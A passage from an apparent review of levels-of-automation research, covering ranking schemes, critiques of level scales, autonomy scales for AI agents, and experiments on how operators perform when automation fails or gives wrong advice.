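Manzey and colleagues built a set of aids that fits these rules. Their participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors broke. One aid diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the necessary actions. The most automated aid did both and then carried out the actions if the operator confirmed them. Each aid adds a stage to what the previous one offered, so nobody is likely to dispute their order.

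The second postulate is easier to dispute when a system supports a later stage *instead of* an earlier one. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal paper on automated decisions in medicine, describes one tool that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant, and others that help select a treatment for breast cancer. It puts them all in the same class because a health professional can disregard their suggestions. Under the second postulate, the treatment tools have the higher degree of automation because choosing a treatment comes after diagnosis. But if "malignant" nearly always leads to the same operation, the diagnosis has in effect determined the treatment too. The postulate is a convention for ranking degrees of automation, and it works best when the later-stage system also does the earlier work, as it usually does in the experiments.

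### Two hospital systems as profiles

A pharmacist could use either of two programs. Program A collects the drug records from the patient's doctor and pharmacy, puts the most important entries first, marks where the home list and the hospital's prescriptions differ, and leaves the rest to her. Program B collects the same records, but also works out the likely reason for each difference and recommends what to do. When she agrees, it fills in a draft prescription for her to complete and send. The grid shows each program's level at each stage, using the five grades from *Algorithms in the court*. A program's levels across the columns make up its profile.

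| Level | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | | | | |
| High | A, B | B | | |
| Intermediate | | | B | |
| Low | | A | | B |
| Manual | | | A | A |

B's profile never drops below A's and lies above it at three stages. B therefore has the higher degree of automation, and nobody needs to decide how much a step in analysis counts against a step in decision making. If *a* and *b* are the levels of the two programs at stage *i*, the comparison requires only that

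$$b_i \ge a_i \text{ for every stage } i, \quad \text{and } b_i > a_i \text{ for at least one.}$$

This condition is enough to establish that B has more automation. The second postulate also allows some rankings that do not meet the condition, such as ranking the treatment tool above the diagnostic tool.

### Two systems that cannot be ranked

Program C works out the likely reason for every discrepancy but gives no advice. For example, it may work out that the hospital stopped a blood-pressure drug because the patient's pressure was too low on arrival. Program D only detects that a drug is missing from the hospital's list. It suggests restarting every missing drug, and the pharmacist decides.

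| Level | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | C, D | C | | |
| Low | | D | D | |
| Manual | | | C | C, D |

C has more automation than D at the analysis stage, but D has some at the decision stage, where C has none. The first postulate ranks C higher and the second ranks D higher. The third doesn't apply because neither program combines both advantages. Ranking them overall would require a conversion between the stages, such as how many steps of decision support equal the step from low to high in analysis. No such conversion exists, and the researchers who proposed the postulates doubted that anyone could establish one.

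A hospital can still choose between the programs by considering a specific risk. If it worries that pharmacists will accept bad advice, D is the obvious concern, since C gives no advice. C may be worse if the worry is that they will stop reading the records. An experimenter can more simply avoid such pairs, as Manzey and colleagues did by making each aid an extension of the one before.

People who write standards and guidance still tend to want a single label. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting the autonomy of medical robots on four dimensions, including what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend and who can override the system, so that one label doesn't hide the differences. It then sorts the robots into four classes from low to high. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) likewise defines autonomy by four dimensions of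 authority and then sets out five levels. A single label does no harm as long as systems gain on all dimensions together. But if one system is higher on one dimension and lower on another, ranking them depends on how much weight each dimension gets. The label hides that choice, which somebody has made, perhaps without noticing.

### More, but not twice as much

Degree of automation is an ordinal scale, so its numbers only give an order. If a researcher numbers manual control 0 and Manzey's three aids 1, 2 and 3, the aid that lists the necessary actions has twice as much automation as the one that only diagnoses. If the researcher instead uses 0, 1, 10 and 11, the order is the same but the first aid has ten times as much. Since nothing favours one numbering over the other, neither ratio is meaningful. Nor is it meaningful to say that two steps up the scale are equally large, or to average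 the degrees of several systems. A researcher can still ask whether people take over less well as the degree of automation rises, because that depends only on the order, but not how much worse they get per unit of automation.

Wei, Macwan and Wieringa (1998) tried to do better in *A Quantitative Measure for Degree of Automation*. They treated the degree as the automated share of all the tasks, with a weight *w* for each task:

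$$D = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{automated}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} w_i}$$

Each task's weight came from its demands, the mental load it causes and its effect on the system's performance. This gives a true proportion with a real zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful, though what it means depends on the weights. In this invented example, a computer does two of the four tasks in a chemical plant.

| Task | Who does it | Equal weights | Weights by mental load | Weights by effect on performance |
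|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the temperature | Computer | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hold the pressure | Computer | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Diagnose faults | Operator | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Plan the next batch | Operator | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Degree of automation | | 50% | 20% | 80% |

If an engineer also automates fault diagnosis, the degree of automation rises from 50 to 75 per cent with equal weights, from 20 to 70 per cent with weights based on mental load, and from 80 to 90 per cent with weights based on effect on performance. The plant is more automated by all three measures, but the degree more than triples when weighted by mental load and grows by only an eighth when weighted by effect on performance.

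## Whether work can be divided into levels

Wei and colleagues' calculation assumes that the chemical plant has the same four tasks whether a person or a computer does them. But once a computer diagnoses the faults, the operator has two new tasks, checking its diagnoses and noticing when the diagnosis program has failed. If all six tasks are weighted equally, automating diagnosis leaves the degree of automation at a half, because the computer goes from doing two of four tasks to three of six.

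Critics have raised problems of this kind since at least 2002. The fullest debate came in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the ten levels of 1999, along with commentaries by other specialists. Kaber wanted to keep levels and add detailed accounts of how people respond to each one. EE World lists some of the complaints his article discussed, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

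### Automation changes the work that remains

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, attacked methods based on substitution, in which a designer hands a function to a machine and expects the rest of the work to stay the same. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the format of Fitts's list. Dekker and Woods argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because people adapt their skills and routines to the new machine, and that counting who does what misses those effects. They said designers should instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

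Suppose the hospital pharmacist, who now reads the software's list of discrepancies, learns which warnings are usually false and starts clearing those in batches at the end of her shift. A profile of levels shows what the software took over but not this new habit, which may cause the next error.

The objection applies more to Fitts's list than to the four-stage model. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and their design procedure includes checks for lost awareness and skill. In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accused Dekker and Woods of caricaturing that framework and making factual and conceptual errors. Dekker and his co-authors had also dismissed situation awareness, workload and trust as "folk models". The reply defended these concepts by citing a large body of experiments that measure them.

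They were right that their model does not assume a simple swap. But its checks test for changes that somebody has already thought of, such as a lower workload. Someone would have to watch the pharmacist use the software to discover her batches. A level can therefore serve as a first guess about a design, but nobody should treat it as a description of the work that will result.

### Who must observe, predict and direct whom

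Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed a method called coactive design to address the question Dekker and Woods had asked. It starts from interdependence, meaning that each party's work depends on the other's even when only one of them is performing the task. The designer asks who could do each part of a job, how reliably, and who could help. The answers lead to three kinds of requirement, covering each party's ability to observe the relevant parts of the other's state, predict what the other will do, and direct the other's behaviour when necessary.

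A submersible might avoid rocks by itself but have trouble in clouds of silt, which the operator can recognise from the picture. On a scale of levels, avoiding rocks is simply the vehicle's job. A designer using coactive design would also show the operator how uncertain the sonar readings are and which way the vehicle is about to turn, and would let her order it to wait. A vehicle could have all or none of these features and still be at Sheridan's level 7.

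Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, proposed using both levels of automation and coactive design. Designers would start with levels to identify feasible divisions of work. They would use coactive design later, in the detailed design and again with prototypes, because it needs data on what each party can do and a planned sequence of work. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, similarly treats the level as one of several choices in a larger model of how people oversee autonomous systems.

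This is a reasonable compromise. With coactive design, designers must still decide whether the operator or the vehicle prevails when the operator orders it to wait and its program is about to make it turn. The method also produces a long table for each system, which makes two systems awkward to compare. But Kaber's sequence has a drawback: a designer who has already given rock avoidance to the vehicle may never ask how the operator could help with it.

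### One level for work that varies

In the 2018 debate, Christopher Miller used an ordinary e-mail filter as a counterexample. Suppose the filter deletes known viruses without telling anyone, moves likely advertising to a folder the user can check, and asks before blocking a new sender. On the 2000 version of Sheridan's scale, it operates at level 9 or 10 for the viruses, level 8 for the advertising and level 5 for the new sender, all within a minute. Giving each of the four stages its own level would not help much, because the level would still vary between messages at the same stage.

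Miller accepted that sorting a continuous range into categories can be very productive if it removes details that obscure a cause. But he doubted that anyone knew enough about people and automation to say which details to remove. He thought researchers needed the better models Kaber was calling for before they could define a good set of levels.

Neelam Naikar's objection concerned changes over time in who does the work. According to Kaber's summary, levels describe who does what, but the designer of a flexible system needs to know who *can* do what. If two operators and a computer can all restart a pump, which of them does it may depend on which is free at the time.

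Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning ran into the same difficulty when they tried to grade realistic work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they went back to a 1998 study in a simulated nuclear control room, where two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm those grades from the activity of the automatic devices and the actions that operators took in their place. One index subtracted the number of manual actions from the number of automatic ones, and another did the same with their total durations. Such indexes can disagree, as an invented pair of scenarios shows.

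| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic actions | 4, lasting 50 minutes in all | 12, lasting 10 minutes in all |
| Manual actions | 9, lasting 10 minutes in all | 3, lasting 30 minutes in all |
| Automatic minus manual, by number | −5 | +9 |
| Automatic minus manual, by minutes | +40 | −20 |

B is more automated when measured by number, but A is more automated when measured by duration. Jamieson and Skraaning tried many indexes but could not match them to the experts' grades, and found that they could justify almost any level for a scenario. They wondered whether levels were "an abstraction without root in reality".

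That conclusion goes further than the result supports. Sheridan's levels are mostly about who chooses, and a controller that holds a pressure steady for fifty minutes adds a lot of automatic activity without making any choice the operator would notice. The 1998 experimenters also deliberately let the level vary with the scenario for realism, so the two were hard to separate. Still, if three experts' grades cannot be recovered from a record of what happened, a designer should be wary of grading a whole control room.

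Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of the concerns. According to Kaber, the changes were meant to account for discontinuities in people's responses to different levels. Such discontinuities, if real, strengthen the case for levels. For example, if people's ability to take over drops sharply once the computer starts choosing for them, a dividing line at that point would be useful, however much variation there is on either side.

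Researchers can also use levels without treating the boundaries as strict. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe four tiers of help from AI but offer them as examples on a spectrum. In their third tier, the AI does its own analysis and recommends a decision. Some systems in this tier show the recommendation immediately, while others first make the person commit to a judgment. The AI does the same work in both cases, and the tier does not distinguish between them, although researchers proposed the second approach because it might keep people thinking.

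### What a level predicts

Even a crude scale of automation would be useful to designers if it predicted how well people will perform. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a commentary on Kaber's article, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that such scales don't predict performance in complex work. They examined a 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues that combined 18 experiments, and found that only four had used participants other than students. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of the four, worse in another, and unrelated to it in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear operators didn't show the expected pattern either.

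Four varied studies are too few to establish that levels make no difference to skilled people. But they leave designers of cockpits and control rooms with little to rely on, and Jamieson and Skraaning did not expect that to change. They quoted a 1985 warning by H. E. Price that methods for dividing functions needed large amounts of data on human performance, which did not exist and "probably never will". *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up*, a more hopeful commentary in the same debate, called for richer models and field studies, and described the data that modern systems collect as an opportunity.

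Some practitioners had already given up on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report on cockpit automation for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of levels and then abandoned them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions independently, and the combinations cannot all be ranked in a single order. At a workshop for drilling engineers in 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger went through both Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Endsley and Kaber's, then asked whether anyone found the concept useful. Nobody said yes, which surprised Jamieson so much that he stood up and asked whether he had understood correctly.

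He and Skraaning had also met design questions on which research on levels offered no useful guidance. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member should handle those exchanges or the whole crew should share them.

Kaber argued for keeping levels because they are useful and because human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned how useful a model can be if it predicts poorly, and replied that the lack of an alternative is not evidence for a theory. They suspected that the problem was the concept rather than the amount of data. They also disputed the suggestion that research on levels was still in its infancy, since it had been going on for 65 years.

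In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan defends the 1978 scale by saying he never meant it to guide design, but this defence does not apply to the 2000 model. Endsley and Wickens have more to defend because they still want to make predictions. Endsley predicts, in general terms, that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what matters and be able to take over. This prediction at least identifies a problem for designers to watch for, and an experiment could prove it wrong.

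### The Defense Science Board's advice

In 2012, six years before the exchange in the journal, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended dropping levels altogether. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* argued that efforts to define levels had drawn attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also argued that a system can be at several levels at once, because it performs many functions simultaneously, with close human control of some and little of others. A drone might hold its altitude unaided while a pilot approves every change of route and an analyst points the camera.

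Slides from the Defense Science Board add that designers often overlook the collaboration between people and machines, and that commanders do not sufficiently understand the trade-offs of using autonomy in a mission. The Board wanted a "reference framework" instead of levels. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a later Pentagon briefing, describes three facets of this framework. For the first, scope of control, a designer would work out which decisions belong to people and which to computers for each kind of user, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a mission. The other two cover how this division changes as the mission proceeds and what the designer gives up by choosing it.

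The Board wanted the military to use autonomy "more aggressively", according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

The Board's reasons are decisive against giving the drone a single level of automation. They are weaker against giving each function its own level, which could easily record that the altitude is automatic and the route is not. However, the designer would then need a new set of levels for each phase of the mission, which would make the scheme similar to the Board's framework.

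### Levels for AI agents

Developers have nonetheless produced new scales for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. They did so partly for the same reason as Sheridan in 1978. *Data Agents* (2026) objects that "data agent" can mean anything from a simple database chatbot to a supposedly autonomous data scientist, and sorts such products into six levels modelled on those for cars.

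Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. They imagine asking the same agent, with the same tools, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports as the user works | Planning, and a request or approval before each action |
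| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then does its share of the work | Taking work over and handing it back, and a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but asks for passwords and for approval of the report's format | Approval of consequential actions, under conditions the user can set |
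| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and from its agency, which depends on its tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Their paper cites neither Sheridan nor his critics, although *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng's five levels, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank.

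Grading by role partly answers Dekker and Woods because it identifies the new job that automation creates, but it doesn't show that people can do that job. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", the same problem that arises with the submersible operator who has approved 400 proposals in a row.

The required controls partly fit Bradshaw and Johnson's approach. A shared view of progress lets the user observe the agent, and the ability to take over lets her direct it. But level 3 may offer no way to take over, and level 5 offers only the off switch. Interdependence doesn't require these limits. A developer could build an agent that works alone for hours and still lets the user step in at any moment, but the scale has no obvious place for such an agent.

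*Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale by Mirsky, on which a level 3 agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person before it gets stuck. The agents in the study sent e-mails, managed files and ran commands on a computer by themselves, but they appeared to be at level 2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. A low level on this scale means that an agent needs more supervision, but indicates little about how much damage it can do. On Feng and colleagues' scale, by contrast, level 2 is a close collaboration in which the user can take over at any point.

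The same role name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, helping only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3, while the agent leads the work.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each system one grade for what it can do, from C1 to C5, and another for what it is allowed to do, from A1 to A5. The first grade sets an upper limit on the second, and the company then considers the risk, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable. One of its systems can find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair. It is capable enough for A4, which would let it pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision,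 but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is only allowed to advise, because a wrong decision about equipment in a well is hard to undo.

The two grades prevent a system from getting more authority merely because it is capable, but the permission scale still has the old problems. At A1 an agent carries out small tasks when a person calls it, while at A2 it only makes recommendations and people carry out everything. A2 therefore automates more of the decisions but less of the action, so neither level is clearly higher. A3 covers agents that wait for approval and also agents that act without it, provided their actions are reversible or the company can limit the harm. Sheridan's scale separates these two kinds of agent, at levels 5 and 7. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic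 AI* (2026) separates approval from reversibility, which it treats as a property of the action, whoever authorises it.

Miller's objection about variation also applies to Feng and colleagues' scale. At level 4, one user might require approval for every login and another only for payments above a thousand dollars. Both agents are at the same level, though the second acts alone far more often. Some newer work deals with variation between tasks by tying the level to a field. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, holds that a claim of autonomy is meaningful only relative to the domain in which the system operates. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the most complex task an agent can complete above a set success rate, and compares the results across kinds of work. This definition makes autonomy measurable, but it covers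 only the agent's ability and leaves out the person's role.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test has a related difficulty. The tester first runs the agent without help and grades it level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until the agent reaches that rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of its tasks alone and 95 per cent with approvals. The same design would be graded level 5 if the required rate were 75 per cent and level 4 if it were 90 per cent. The test therefore partly measures how much help the agent needs, which the definition was supposed to keep separate from its level.

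A lower level does not necessarily mean less risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so, and conclude that the risks are similar if a simple approval is enough. Neither they nor Zheng and colleagues tested how often users notice a bad plan and refuse it.

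## What happens to operators as automation increases

A user who approves an agent's plans has to notice the bad ones, and an operator whose automation fails has to do its work by hand. Since about 1990, experimenters have tested how well people do both, mostly in simulators, by giving them a machine that works well for a while and then stops or goes wrong. Designers often conclude from this research that they should choose an intermediate level of automation, high enough to help but low enough to keep the operator involved. This advice comes mainly from two experiments by Endsley and her colleagues, and neither supports it very firmly.

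### The case for intermediate levels

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules to reach a decision. They varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed, people with a poor grasp of the situation also took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought this was probably because people had shifted from working out answers to passively taking them in. If so, people who keep making some of the decisions should be better prepared for a failure.

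That is a good reason to leave people some of the work, but it doesn't point to a particular level of automation. According to Manzey and colleagues, the greatest loss occurred in the group with a "consensual" expert system, which resembled an aid that acts once the operator confirms its plan. Such an aid is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, near the middle.

The second experiment tested all ten of Endsley and Kaber's levels on 30 students. Coloured boxes of different sizes drifted towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for completely eliminating boxes and received penalties for letting them reach the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

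Kaber and Endsley describe four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked SAGAT questions. If each student did four trials in all, spread evenly over the levels of automation, only six trials at each level included failures.

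| Measure | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | Levels 2 and 3, where the computer helps carry out the student's own plan | Level 1 (manual), and levels where student and computer generate options together |
| Boxes missed | Levels 7 and 8 | Level 1 |
| Recovery when the automation cut out | Levels where the student still picked boxes one at a time | Levels 3 and 8, where boxes waited in a queue |
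| Understanding of the situation | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the student did not have to select an option alone | The other levels |

Level 3 produced some of the best performance while the computer worked and some of the worst when it failed. Kaber and Endsley thought that students who were lining up future boxes paid less attention to the present, including the computer's failure. Students' understanding was better at several of the highest levels, including full automation, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris had found. Kaber and Endsley attributed the better understanding to the students' lighter workload.

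They still concluded in favour of intermediate levels. Their results support only the narrower claim that it matters what an intermediate level leaves people to do. An operator who acts step by step and one who fills a queue both share the work with a computer, but only the first is watching what is happening now.

### Eighteen experiments combined

By 2013 there were enough experiments for Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues to combine 18 of them to test the routine-failure trade-off, the claim that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails. This is also called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning later criticised the analysis for its reliance on students.

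The experiments were hard to combine because they used different measures, such as the time people took to identify a fault or the accuracy of their decisions, and few reported the size of their effects in a comparable form. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by how well people performed. If the difference between two conditions was not statistically significant, they received a tied rank.

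They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of conditions. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher rank on the outcome, and *D* the number in which it has the lower. Let *n*<sub>1</sub> be the number of pairs that differ in automation and *n*<sub>2</sub> the number that differ on the outcome. With ties allowed for,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

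Tau is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if neither direction predominates.

In the space capsule experiment, for example, which was one of the 18, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups, who worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone diagnosed and managed faults by hand in the first block. Three groups then had an automated aid for three blocks and lost it in the last, while the fourth group worked by hand throughout.

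Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults, or had diagnosed them and listed the necessary actions, controlled the oxygen level better in the last block than in the first, so they had evidently kept learning. Students whose aid had also carried out the actions controlled it slightly worse than they had at the start, although their ability to diagnose faults had not suffered.

For return-to-manual performance, then, the two less automated aids tie, and each beats the most automated one. The three aids make three pairs, of which two differ in performance, both against automation:

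$$\tau = \frac{0 - 2}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \approx -0.82$$

Onnasch and colleagues calculated a tau for each experiment and took the mean.

| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance of the automated task | 16 | +.51 |
| Routine performance of other tasks at the same time | 8 | +.29 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

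(The text of their article gives the second mean as .03, but the table has .291, which fits the individual experiments.)

The effects are in the directions expected from the trade-off, but the strength of the evidence varies. The result for routine performance is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for situation awareness only just reached statistical significance, and the result for workload just missed it. Of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance, five found that it fell with more automation, three found practically no relation, and one found that it rose.

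Onnasch and colleagues have workload rising steeply with automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, with a tau of +.80, but *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports lower workload when the computer selected the options. If the sign is wrong, correcting it changes the mean tau for workload to −.38 and strengthens the case that automation reduces workload.

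These numbers don't measure how much worse people get. An experiment in which operators took two seconds longer and one in which they lost control of the plant can both have a tau of −1. Ranking also discards differences that aren't statistically significant. When Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft, the controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so it counted as zero in the ranking.

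### Where the loss begins

Onnasch and colleagues also singled out six experiments in which the less automated system helped only with information and the more automated one also helped to choose or carry out actions. In these, the mean for routine performance rose from +.51 to +.68, and the mean for return-to-manual performance fell from −.34 to −.90. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable once a machine takes over some of the choosing. On this account, people keep their understanding of the situation up to date by choosing actions themselves.

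The published −.90 is weaker evidence for this idea than it looks, because according to the table of individual results, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. The results were −.82 in Manzey and colleagues' experiment and −1 in an earlier one by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, both from the same group in Berlin. Their mean is −.91, which must be where the published −.90 comes from. The mean of the remaining seven experiments is only −.17, so these two also account for much of the overall figure.

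Worse, tau can't show where a loss begins. The table below compares Manzey and colleagues' result with the one that the proposed boundary predicts.

| | Aid diagnoses | Aid also recommends | Aid also acts | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the boundary | Good | Poor | Poor | −.82 |
| Found by Manzey and colleagues | Good | Good | Poor | −.82 |

The two patterns have the same tau because each contains one tie and two pairs that go against automation. In the actual data, students who received recommendations took over just as well as those who received only a diagnosis. Performance fell at the next stage, when the aid began to carry out the actions. Students in Endsley and Kaber's experiment also recovered less well if they had been removed from implementing actions. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping people involved in both choosing and acting, and the advice about acting is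 better supported.

They also argued that, because return-to-manual performance tended to fall as automation rose, each further step seems to add risk, so no intermediate level gives the benefits without the drawbacks. That may be true, but tau is too coarse to show it. A mean tau of −.34 would also fit performance that stays level over several steps and then drops sharply, in which case the best design would be the one just before the drop.

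### Wrong advice

Operators need different skills to handle an aid that gives a wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty than to handle automation that stops. A stoppage is obvious, but with a wrong answer the operator has to doubt the aid before seeing any reason to take over.

Manzey and colleagues also tested whether students would follow an aid when it was wrong. Near the end of the fourth block, the aid misdiagnosed a fault after getting the previous 18 right. The students knew the aid could make mistakes, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. Six of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed faults followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of the 14 whose aid also recommended actions and five of the 14 whose aid carried them out. The differences between these groups could easily be due to chance. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students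 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who missed the aid's mistake, seven had checked the readings incompletely or not at all. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. But they spent the same few seconds on each reading as always, while students who caught the mistake spent noticeably longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the eleven looked without taking the information in, much as Bainbridge had said of operators who copy numbers into a log.

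A second experiment followed up with 88 students, who used only the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the student was asked what the readings had shown. Some who accepted it had skipped a check, some had looked but could not report what they saw, and some knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis but trusted the aid anyway. Tracking how often operators open the right screens would identify only the first group. The experiment also showed that one failure affects people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice does, which suggests exposing operators to some bad advice during training.

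It is less clear whether a higher degree of automation makes wrong advice more dangerous. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which simulator pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but the recommendations did more harm, even though the pilots could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice didn't fit. Rovira and colleagues found something similar with military decisions, where specific recommendations did the most damage when they were wrong.

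Lorenz and colleagues, however, used an earlier version of the space capsule and found that people took over better from an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than from one that only recommended actions. People with the more automated aid had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The veto window gave them a fixed amount of time to check, whereas Manzey and colleagues' students could save time by pressing "confirm" quickly. Those with the most automated aid did, accepting diagnoses in about 21 seconds, against 28 for the other two groups, although all three aids offered the same diagnoses. A small detail of the interface may therefore matter as much as the degree of automation.

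### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Most of this evidence comes from students who had learned the task a few hours or days before. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same effects in licensed operators. Eight crews worked in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, which reproduces the whole plant instead of a single task. They carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and three times with a computerised procedure system that automated progressively more of the work. In each scenario a valve failed to close.

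More automation neither made the crews worse at dealing with the valve nor reduced their workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the trade-off predicts it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in a reply the same year, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation). The most important is that the automation never failed. The broken valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system kept working. A crew with a good assistant may well find a broken valve faster than a crew without one, so there is no reason to expect more assistance to worsen performance. To test the trade-off, the experimenters would have had to switch the procedure system off without warning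 or have it recommend a wrong step.

Their objection to the measure of situation awareness is nearly as damaging. Jamieson and Skraaning had asked operators to rate how important various plant parameters were, but an operator can know that a valve's position is crucial without knowing whether the valve is open. A good answer may therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant. The questions also came at the end of the scenario, after the crews had had time to work out what had happened.

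Wickens and colleagues pointed out that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, so half of the trade-off went untested. They also objected to how the study treated the operators' own ratings. Operators reported reliably worse out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. Their choice is defensible, since people are poor judges of what they have missed, but it is awkward to collect ratings and then set them aside because they disagree with the performance results.

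The remaining objection is that eight crews may be too few. In a standard comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.15 times the standard deviation, across crews, of the difference between conditions. That is a very large effect, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. Repetition may also have hidden a loss, because automation mainly harms people who aren't expecting trouble, and a crew that has already met one stuck valve will hardly be surprised by the next.

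So the experiment doesn't refute the trade-off, but it gives it little support, because there is still no convincing demonstration with experienced crews in a realistic control room. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge this and call the question open.

Another experiment aimed at nuclear power did find the trade-off, but with a much simpler task. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, built a simulated chemical plant that makes an invented substance called Pantheradine. The plant shares some features with proposed small reactors, such as two product streams with changing requirements, but is simple enough for a psychology student to learn to run. They compared manual control, an intermediate level at which the computer proposed actions and the person chose, full automation, and adaptable automation, in which the person decided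 which of four tasks to hand over.

With more automation, the plant ran better in normal conditions, but people had poorer situation awareness and handled faults less well. Manual control performed worst in normal conditions but better when the automation failed. Adaptable automation, which Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped would avoid this trade-off, outperformed the intermediate level in normal conditions but was no better for situation awareness or handling faults. A first experiment with 101 students had found no difference between the two.

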